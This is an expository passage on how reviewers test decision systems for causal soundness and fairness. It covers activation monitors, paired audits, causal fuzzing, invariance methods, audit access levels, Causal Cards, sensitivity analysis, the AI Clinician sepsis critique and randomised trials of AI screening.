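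Anthropic is responding with monitors that inspect activations. Some monitors it already runs use tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The fact that several explanations can fit the same computation matters less for a monitor than for a full account, because a developer can test whether the monitor's warnings match what the model does next. A bank could likewise check whether a reading of "neighbourhood" inside its model predicts which decisions change when someone changes the address.

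### What a complete account would leave open

The bank's network with h₁ and h₂ needs no further interpretation, since its whole computation fits on three lines, but those lines do not show whether the bank is right to use it. The bank assumes that people will repay if they have at least the repayment left over each month. That may be false for someone whose expenses are low only because she is staying with relatives until the spring. No experiment on h₁ could reveal this error, because it would change a value in the program, not anyone's finances.

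Faithful written reasoning has the same limit. A language model might write that it approved an applicant because he has a savings account and people with savings accounts repay their loans. Even if that sentence described the computation exactly, opening an account might not make a person more likely to repay, as in the earlier example of careful and careless borrowers. A reviewer could use the sentence to identify which claim to check, but would need evidence about borrowers to check it.

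## Testing a system from outside by changing its inputs and surroundings

Reviewers who cannot see a system's weights or activations can still submit cases to it and compare its answers. The simplest test changes one input, leaves the others as they are, and checks whether the output changes. If f is the system and z stands for everything else on an applicant's form, the effect of flipping sex is:

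f(man, z) − f(woman, z)

A paired-application audit applies the same idea to a whole organisation. An auditor might send a bank two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or in a first name that suggests it. Social scientists have long tested employers this way with matched CVs. They need many pairs because two clerks, or one clerk on two different days, may treat identical files differently. Most scoring programs give identical files identical scores, so one pair with different scores shows that sex made a difference for that applicant. A pair with equal scores shows much less, because the program might use sex only for some applicants, such as part-time workers, so the auditor has to vary the rest of the form too. The changes that revealed differences between equally accurate kidney injury models were also tests of this type.

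### When a flip finds nothing

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a formula that ignores sex:

score = 2 × weekly hours worked

Suppose also that women in the bank's data work five hours a week less than men because of their sex, perhaps because employers offer them shorter shifts. With U for everything else that affects a person's hours:

hours = 40 − 5 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + U

If a reviewer changes only the sex of a woman who works 33 hours and scores 66, her hours and score stay the same, so the reviewer finds no effect. To include the effect of sex on hours, the reviewer first calculates her U by subtracting the average woman's 35 hours from her 33, which gives −2. A man with the same U would work 38 hours and score 76, which is 10 points more. If the reviewer had instead given her the average man's 40 hours, the difference would have been 14 points, but four of those would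 have come from ignoring her U, not from sex.

Flipping the applicant's sex correctly shows that the formula does not use sex. The second calculation shows how many points an applicant loses by being a woman, if the claim about working hours is true. Neither result settles whether the bank is acting unfairly, since it may have a good reason to consider hours.

### Causal fuzzing and CAFÉ

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to find faults. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) proposes causal fuzzing, which uses a causal diagram to decide which inputs have to change together. The method is intended for testing machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of some information from a trained model, for instance because a regulator has banned the model from using a person's sex.

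Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *CAFÉ*, turn the idea into a complete test. The reviewer needs the model's outputs, some test cases, a diagram of what the banned feature affects, and data for estimating those effects. The test has five steps:

1. For each input that the diagram places downstream of the banned feature, fit an equation that predicts it from its direct causes.
2. For each test case, set the banned feature to two different values, such as man and woman.
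3. Recalculate the downstream inputs for each value, keeping the person's own unexplained variation (U in the loan example).
4. Run the model on both versions and record the difference.
5. Average the absolute differences over all test cases.

CAFÉ raises an alarm if the average is reliably above zero. A reviewer can also hold some downstream inputs fixed to find out which route carries the influence.

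Mazhar and Galhotra first tried CAFÉ on two simulated networks for which they knew the true effects. For each network, they tested 60 models that still depended on the banned feature and 15 that did not. CAFÉ flagged every model that depended on the feature and none of the others. Of the 60 dependent models, 15 had been retrained without the banned column, the most obvious remedy, yet 84 percent of the feature's influence remained in one network and 93 percent in the other. Flipping the input and SHAP both missed all of these retrained models because the models no longer had that input.

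They then used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records for predicting income. After they retrained a model without the sex column, flipping inputs showed no influence of sex, but CAFÉ estimated that 94 percent of the original influence remained. This influence passed through a column that records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife. When they removed education instead, an estimated 32 percent of its influence remained, and removing occupation as well lowered this only to 27 percent.

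Nobody knows the true figures for the Adult data, so these estimates depend on the causal order the researchers declared. They put demographic facts first, then education, family status, employment, and finally hours and capital, and allowed each variable to affect every later one. The categories "husband" and "wife" almost certainly depend on sex, so the finding that influence remains is more secure than the 94 percent figure.

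An average effect across everyone can hide how much a system depends on an input. On the Adult data, causal fuzzing showed that age had a moderate influence overall but a dominant one among people under 40. In a simulated case, one causal path raised the output by 0.53 and another lowered it by 0.50, nearly cancelling it out. A reviewer who accepted small total effects would have passed that model, even though it relied heavily on both paths. A later change to either path could have exposed that dependence.

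CAFÉ can also distinguish between information that a network contains and information that affects its output. In a test with chest X-rays, the hospital still had some influence on the prediction after its name was removed from the data, because the scanner's style still affected the prediction. In a control, hospital and scanner style shared a common cause but neither affected the other. The network's activations still contained some information about the hospital, but CAFÉ correctly showed that the hospital had no causal influence on the output.

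### What a missing path costs

If a reviewer of the loan formula leaves the arrow from sex to hours out of the diagram, CAFÉ will hold hours fixed and report zero, just as a flip does. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that the method does not test paths missing from the diagram. In their simulations, deleting the arrow from the banned feature to its most influential effect did not make CAFÉ miss any failures, but only because other declared routes, which the loan formula lacks, still carried some influence.

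Unnecessary arrows cause false alarms instead. When the researchers added an arrow from the banned feature to an input it did not affect, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93 percent of the clean models in one network and 80 percent in the other. They recommend including doubtful arrows anyway and checking the ones that trigger alarms. This is sensible when a developer is testing its own software and a false alarm means some extra work, but riskier in a discrimination dispute, where a doubtful arrow could produce a false accusation.

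The fitted equations can also be wrong. If only three of the five hours in the loan example were an effect of sex, and the other two came from how the bank collected its data, the test would still give 10 points when the correct figure is 6. A later section covers how a reviewer can justify a diagram and its equations.

### Relations that stay the same across environments

A reviewer can compare environments in which conditions differ, such as the two hospitals in the earlier example, instead of declaring a diagram. A cause should keep the same relation to the outcome in all of them, but a symptom of the outcome might not.

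Invariant causal prediction is a procedure for identifying which inputs cause an outcome by comparing data from different environments. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) traces its underlying principle to work by Peters and colleagues in 2016. The analyst tests whether the outcome depends on each possible set of inputs in the same way in every environment, and keeps the sets that pass. The procedure identifies as causes only the inputs that appear in all of those sets.

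Suppose that 40 percent of students with poor attendance drop out, compared with 10 percent of other students. At college A, 50 percent of students have poor attendance, and at college B, 80 percent do. At both colleges, 90 percent of students who drop out ask for a copy of their transcript. Of those who stay, 10 percent ask for one at A and 50 percent at B, where local employers want to see transcripts.

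| Group | Dropout rate at A | Dropout rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 25% | 34% |
| Poor attendance | 40% | 40% |
| Asked for a transcript | 75% | 48% |
| Poor attendance and asked for a transcript | 86% | 55% |

Only attendance passes, so the procedure identifies it as a cause. If both colleges had the same share of students with poor attendance, the overall dropout rates would match too. The empty set of inputs would then pass, and the procedure would identify no cause. This caution is a strength, but an analyst learns nothing from environments that are too similar. The procedure also assumes no hidden common causes and no direct effect of the environment on the outcome. If college B also had better advisers, even attendance would fail the test.

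A reviewer can check a deployed system similarly by comparing outcomes among people with the same score at different sites. A difference may mean the score relies on something unstable, such as transcript requests. It may also mean one site's staff act on the scores more effectively, so the reviewer has to know how each site uses them.

### The record of invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to build this idea into training. The network learns a representation Φ of the inputs, and a final step w turns that representation into a prediction. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. Training then aims to:

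minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best final step for Φ in every environment

This is hard to compute, so practical versions add a penalty. The best-known one treats w as a single number that multiplies the output, and penalises the network if changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the error in any environment:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the method often does no better than ordinary training. Under mild conditions, a model that uses only unstable features can meet the method's requirement in the training environments with a lower error than the best stable model, so training would select it. In the non-linear case, a model can come extremely close to meeting the objective and still do worse than chance in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

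Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss a stable relation even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They attribute this to the gap between the full objective and the penalty used in its place, and they also find that the method is extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) reports that the outcome depends heavily on the starting values. Researchers have since proposed many variants, but in 2023 *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* still found a large gap between the ideal and practical methods.

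A developer's statement that it trained a system for invariance is therefore weak evidence that the system relies on causes. A reviewer should ask how well the system performs in environments that the developer did not use in training.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Good performance in enough changed environments would be much stronger evidence. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve some outcome. Its regret δ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, measured in expected utility:

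δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

The proof includes a procedure for recovering the causal model. The reviewer needs a list of the environment's variables, the utility function, and the agent's decisions after each change, but no access to the agent's internals. The procedure produces a causal diagram of every variable that affects the utility, along with its probabilities.

Suppose a system has to label a randomly chosen worker as ill or well, and earns one point for a correct label. Dust at work may cause the illness. The reviewer does not know that 70 percent of workers would be ill if everyone were exposed to dust, and 20 percent if nobody were.

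1. The reviewer tells the system that everyone has been exposed, and it answers "ill".
2. The reviewer describes a mixed group, in which a share q consists of exposed workers and the rest are certain to be well.
3. The reviewer varies q to find the point at which the system switches between "ill" and "well".

At the switching point, both answers earn the same on average. "Ill" earns 0.7q points and "well" earns 1 − 0.7q, so a system with no regret switches at q = 0.714. The reviewer does not know the 0.7 but can calculate it from the switching point:

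P(ill | do(dust)) = 1 / (2q) = 0.7

A similar series of questions about unexposed workers, mixed with workers who are certain to be ill, gives 20 percent. The two figures differ, so dust must affect illness. For larger diagrams, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

If the system has some regret, the answers are less exact. With a regret of up to 0.05 points, the system could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the reviewer's estimate could range from 67 to 74 percent. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that the reviewer may miss weak causal links.

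The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of interventions on every variable in the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. Most importantly, the agent's decisions must not affect the environment. This holds when a system labels a worker as ill, since the label does not make him ill, but it fails when a system advises a student in order to change whether she stays. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this last restriction by proving a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings.

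Even so, a reviewer can use the procedure to check whether a system's causal assumptions are true only after establishing that its regret is low. That requires knowing the best decision after each change, which usually takes experiments or a trustworthy simulator. Otherwise, the recovered diagram shows only how the system acts. For example, a system that treated asthma as protective could yield a coherent diagram in which asthma prevents deaths.

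The theorem is more immediately useful for questioning a developer's claims. If a company promises that its system will adapt to any hospital without retraining, it implies that the system has learned what causes what. Ordinary records rarely contain enough information to learn this, so a reviewer can ask where the causal knowledge came from.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that face new goals instead of new environments. Here the reviewer offers the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. A maintenance robot, for instance, might either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice reveals which route is more likely to work. Many such choices allow the reviewer to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads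 to a particular next state. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the estimate P̂ is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0 and a true probability of 50 percent, the estimate is within 10 percentage points if n = 51 and within 5 if n = 201. The researchers tested a simplified procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

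The result applies only if the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities, so the theorem is little help with a system that makes a single decision about each person. The probabilities also do not always show causal direction. If two features of the environment change together at each step, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

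### How far past behaviour predicts new behaviour

Reviewers have usually seen a system work in only one or two settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what can be inferred in that case. It assumes that the system chooses whatever is best according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the original setting.

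In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40 percent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half of them do well with treatment 0. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but the other 60 percent of patients have never had this blood pressure, so the records do not show how they would respond:

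| | Lowest possible share who do well | Highest possible share who do well |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 80% |

Treatment 1 could therefore be up to 80 percentage points better or 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match all the observations but favour different treatments. The system could be using either model, so the reviewer cannot rule out either decision.

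Sometimes the limits are narrow enough to rule a decision out, especially if the new condition was already common in the original setting. Observing the system in more environments also narrows the limits. But if the reviewer knows only that certain variables will change in some way, but not how, they can't rule out any decision based on past behaviour.

The result for fairness is just as negative. Under their definition, a system is fair if its own causal model implies that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible both with a system that meets this standard and with one that falls far short of it. Paired applications are still useful, because they test whether the output changes, not what the system's causal model implies about people's lives.

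### What query-only access leaves out

All of these tests treat the system as a black box. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, input changes and manual searches for failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Searches guided by that information |
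| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Patching, stronger searches for failures, and tests for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

Casper and colleagues argue that a reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures are easy to miss. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that there are none. A reviewer also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks improper answers, the model behind it may still be just as faulty. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

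Many of these limits matter less for a small loan formula than for a large language model, but a reviewer of a loan system still needs some outside-the-box information. To use CAFÉ, which queries only the model's outputs, the reviewer has to know which inputs the bank calculates from other inputs. The bank's documentation is the natural place to find this out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer of the risks that come with deeper access, and show how the actual system behaves. The paper treats query access as the minimum an audit needs, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that rigorous audits need more. Documents alone would not be enough, since the system in use may not match its description.

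Developers often resist giving reviewers deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting reviewers run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises under confidentiality rules, as inspectors do in other industries. But Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy report in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that competition is making companies more restrictive. A company's own staff typically have white-box access, regulators have grey- or white-box access, and hired outside auditors have grey-box access. Independent researchers and civil society groups can usually only send queries.

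## Checking assumptions against the world with causal diagrams, sensitivity analysis and trials

Testing a college's software cannot show whether meeting an adviser keeps students enrolled. The methods in this section either supply evidence about the people affected or measure how much a conclusion depends on evidence that nobody has. They work for both readable and opaque systems because they do not depend on how a system computes its scores.

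### Putting assumptions on record

Somebody has to state an assumption before anyone can check it. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that organisations have no excuse for leaving their assumptions unstated. However hard a network is to interpret, somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. Kroll considers it a category error to call such a system inscrutable, because this treats people's choices as a property of the machinery. He wants policy to make organisations record their assumptions, design choices and reasons for judging a system adequate, instead of explaining every output.

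One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers earn more. Wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, so Kroll thinks a lender should reject the model during validation. To do so, the lender has to know that the model uses clothing, but not how each weight contributes. A reviewer can then ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the lender rejected, and how the lender knows that the system meets them in practice. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when a developer deploys an inadequate system without asking such questions.

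His argument is more convincing for assumptions that people made than for dependences that arose in training. Nobody on the pneumonia project decided that asthma protects patients, so no design document would have mentioned it. But the researchers wrote down their assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. A doctor who read it could have named asthma as an exception without looking at a model.

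### Causal Cards

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, propose a standard form for this kind of record, the Causal Card. They designed it for claims about why a system's outcomes differ between groups, but its six entries also suit the college's claim about advising. An invented card might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Advisers contact students with high scores. The college claims that this lowers dropout among them. |
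| Causal representation | A diagram drawn by staff, in which motivation affects both advising and dropout |
| Assumptions and omissions | The college has no record of motivation and uses attendance in its place. The data do not cover money troubles. |
| Stability | The estimated effect falls by half when analysts adjust for attendance. |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Continue advising, but do not advertise an effect until a trial has measured it. |

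A claim's status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Each claim has its own status because the same diagram may support one claim well and another badly.

To show why such a card is needed, Zanna and colleagues ran three causal discovery programs on the Adult census data. The PC program starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes links where the data show independence. It assumes there are no hidden common causes. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) works similarly but allows for hidden common causes, so it often leaves the direction of an arrow undecided. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the diagram fits the data.

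PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a path from sex to income, but none from race. Among race, sex, age and marital status, FCI found a fully directed path to income only from marital status. No such path appeared in all three diagrams.

GES found no path from race to income in these data. An analyst who ran only that program might report that race does not affect income, which the result does not support. The data contain no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so the programs could not have found a path through any of them. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three diagrams are equally credible, and knowledge of the subject could rule some out. They also have not tested whether analysts and managers would use the cards well.

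### Committing to a diagram in advance

After a complaint, a bank could choose whichever causal diagram makes its decisions look fairest. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) want the bank to publish its diagram before it uses the system. The bank would mark each path from a protected characteristic, such as sex, as allowed or forbidden. Each decision record would include a hash of the diagram, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank would also combine the hashes of its decision records in a tree, so a reviewer could check any one of 10,000 records using about three other hashes.

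Their measure of discrimination, the causal harm rate, is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed and the effect travelled only along forbidden paths:

harm rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ decision_i(man, forbidden paths only) ≠ decision_i(woman, forbidden paths only) ]

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose overall mix matched published statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When sex affected decisions only through allowed paths, the harm rate was zero, although the model approved 32.1 percent of men and 25.5 percent of women. When they added direct discrimination, the harm rate rose to 43.0 percent. When discrimination worked through age instead, the harm rate was 38.6 percent, even though the approval gap was only about 10 percentage points.

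They then deleted the arrow for direct discrimination from the diagram but left the discrimination in the simulation. The measured harm rate fell from 43.0 to 1.2 percent, below their limit of 5 percent, so the bank would have passed. The hash would have proved that the bank had not changed its diagram, but the diagram was wrong from the start. Adding an unnecessary arrow raised the measured rate only to 44.5 percent in this test.

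Two experts drew up the original diagram. They agreed fairly well on which arrows to include (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less on which paths were acceptable (0.74). But two experts can agree because they both make the same mistake. Data also could not settle their disagreements about what is acceptable.

### False authority

Zanna and colleagues use the term "causal authority" for the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when assigning blame or approving a system. They worry that this weight can exceed the evidence, because readers of a finished diagram may mistake its authors' choices for facts. A cryptographic signature could make the problem worse by adding certainty that is unrelated to whether the causal explanation is correct.

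Zanna and colleagues point out that an organisation may also play down the uncertainty when it wants approval and emphasise it when it wants to delay a remedy. Causal Cards allow this, since they set no numerical threshold for calling a claim stable and no general rule for which alternative diagrams to compare. A bank could compare only diagrams that lead to the conclusion it wants.

This is a good reason not to count a diagram as evidence, but assumptions should still be written down. A bank that publishes no diagram still relies on causal assumptions, and outsiders will find it harder to spot any mistake in them. In the simulation, anyone who read the published diagram could have asked why it had no arrow from sex to the decision. The benefit depends on whether outsiders know enough to ask and whether the bank has to answer.

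### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Analysts often cannot rule out a hidden confounder, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. A widely used measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

Suppose patients who received a treatment had a 20 percent lower risk of dying than similar patients who did not, which is a risk ratio of 0.8. The formula needs a ratio above 1, so the analyst first takes the inverse, 1/0.8 = 1.25:

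E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))
= 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.81

A hidden factor with equally strong links to treatment and death could explain the treatment's entire apparent benefit only if its risk ratio with each were at least 1.81, after adjusting for the recorded factors. For example, frailty could do so if it were 1.81 times as common among untreated patients and made death 1.81 times as likely.

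The formula comes from a limit on what confounding can do. If a hidden factor is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk by b, the largest risk ratio it can create is:

ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, a risk ratio of 1.25 gives a value of 1.81 for each. The two links do not have to be equal, so a factor that is only 1.5 times as common in one group can still explain the difference if it multiplies the risk by 2.5.

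A large E-value does not rule out a hidden factor as the explanation for a result. In the first example about college advising, 16 percent of advised students dropped out, compared with 34 percent of the others. The inverse risk ratio is 34/16 = 2.125, which gives an E-value of about 3.7. Few hidden factors are that strong, but motivation explained the entire difference. Unmotivated students were four times as common among those who were not advised, and they were four times as likely to drop out as motivated students.

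Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval around the 0.8 ran from 0.65 to 0.98, the E-value for 0.98 would be only 1.16, so a weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect. The E-value does not show whether a strong enough confounder exists, so people who know how doctors choose patients need to judge that. It also does not account for other faults, such as wrongly recorded outcomes.

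Kareem and Çeliktaş used a different sensitivity analysis. They added a simulated hidden confounder, strengthened it in steps, and recalculated the harm rate each time. At the strongest setting, the lower end of the confidence interval was still about 21 percent, so their finding of direct discrimination held. But they used the correct diagram, and the test does not protect a reviewer whose diagram lacks the arrow for discrimination.

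### Limits on what a decision rule would achieve

An organisation usually wants to know the value of a whole decision rule, or policy, which is the average outcome if everyone were treated according to it. Hidden confounding makes this value uncertain, but an analyst can calculate a range for it by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding is.

Let e(x) be the share of patients with record x who received the treatment, and e(x, u) the share among those who also have a hidden characteristic u. One common approach, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that the hidden characteristic changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ:

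1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. The earlier hospital example, in which 400 of 500 treated patients and 100 of 500 untreated patients recovered, shows what happens as Λ grows. Among treated patients, 20 percent did not recover. If Λ = 2, the share of untreated patients who would not have recovered with treatment lies between half and twice that figure, or 10 to 40 percent. So if the hospital treated everyone, the recovery rate would be between these values:

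Lowest: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%
Highest: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%

The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Limit on hidden confounding | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Λ = 1.5 | 75–83% | 17–25% |
| Λ = 2 | 70–85% | 15–30% |
| Λ = 4 | 50–88% | 13–50% |
| No limit | 40–90% | 10–60% |

Under current practice, 500 of the 1,000 patients recover. Treating everyone would therefore improve on current practice for any Λ below 4. A cautious hospital could adopt the new policy if it had good reason to believe that no hidden characteristic changes the odds of treatment fourfold or more.

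An analyst cannot determine the right value of Λ from the records, but can get a sense of scale by leaving out a recorded factor, such as age, and calculating how much the odds of treatment change. If age changes them by a factor of 1.5, a hidden factor with Λ = 4 would have to matter far more to doctors than age does. Some hidden factors do matter that much. In model B, where the treatment has no effect, doctors treat exactly the patients with a hidden trait, so no finite Λ is large enough. A hospital that assumed Λ = 2 would wrongly rule out model B.

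### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Evaluating a policy becomes much harder when it makes a series of decisions about each patient. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example, the AI Clinician. Every four hours, this system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-run result.

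The AI Clinician learned from patient records and treated no patients during its development. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that the records covered 96,000 patients. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the system's choices were, on average, reliably better than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system recommended.

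Analysts often estimate the value of such a policy by importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. If π_new and π_doctors are the probabilities of choosing action a_t in state s_t, a patient's weight is:

w = Π_t [ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctors(a_t | s_t) ]

If the new policy recommends exactly one action at each step, π_new is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. A single disagreement between the doctor and the policy therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero. Even if doctors agree with each recommendation 70 percent of the time, the chance that they agree 13 times in a row is 0.7¹³, or about 1 percent.

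Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how serious this is. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, studied a similar sepsis system. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. With one estimation method, the best policy appeared to be never to give fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither counted towards that policy's score, and they had been less ill to begin with.

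Low mortality among patients whose treatment matched the recommendation can be just as misleading. Suppose a hospital has 800 mild cases, of whom 5 percent die with or without drugs, and 200 severe cases, of whom 40 percent die with drugs and 60 percent without. Doctors give drugs to 10 percent of the mild cases and 90 percent of the severe ones. A policy of never giving drugs then looks excellent:

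| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the policy (no drugs) | 740 | 48 | 6.5% |
| Treatment differed from the policy (drugs) | 260 | 76 | 29.2% |

But if the hospital adopted this policy, deaths would rise from 124 to 160. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their trained policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone. All three graphs had a similar U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero.

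Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticise the AI Clinician. They point out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the developers' own comparison. They also argue that importance sampling favours the system in hard cases. When a patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the system's score if the system would have treated the patient differently.

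Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours. This is weaker evidence against the original, because they used a sicker group of patients and one-hour periods. They had asked for the original code but had not received it after several months. Komorowski and colleagues later gave further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

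This shows that a system can score well on old records and still give advice that would kill patients, though it doesn't prove that the AI Clinician's advice is bad. *Position* (2024) points out that researchers have still not agreed on a standard way to evaluate such systems. Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors already use often, reporting how many patients the estimate actually depends on, and using the results to suggest small changes worth exploring.

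### Randomising the use of a system

In a randomised trial of a decision system, chance determines who works with the system and who goes without it. The difference in average outcomes estimates the effect of using it:

E[Y | do(system in use)] − E[Y | do(system not in use)]

Randomisation removes confounding, so a trial can estimate an effect without a causal diagram. The estimate also reflects everything that happens between a score and an outcome, such as staff ignoring an alert.

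Researchers must choose whether to randomise patients, staff or whole organisations. A doctor who sees a model's predictions for some patients may start treating the others differently, which makes the model's effect harder to measure. To avoid this, researchers can give the model to only some of the doctors. In the radiotherapy example, 55 percent of patients would survive if doctors worked without the model and 45 percent if they used it. A trial with several hundred patients in each group would probably detect this harm, which researchers would miss if they looked only at the rising AUC.

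*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect cancers. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. This method assumes that a second radiologist would find few additional cancers in the mammograms with lower scores.

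The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Counting only cancers found at screening could mislead, because a system might find more cancers that would never have harmed anyone while missing dangerous ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
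| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more and narrowly succeeded. The trial therefore shows that the AI method was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but it does not show that the method was better. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed that the AI method reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

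### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Graduation is harder to study in a trial than cancer screening because it happens years after the prediction. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored middle school students from 2012 to 2023, and nobody randomised its use. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) instead used a feature of the system that works like a small trial.

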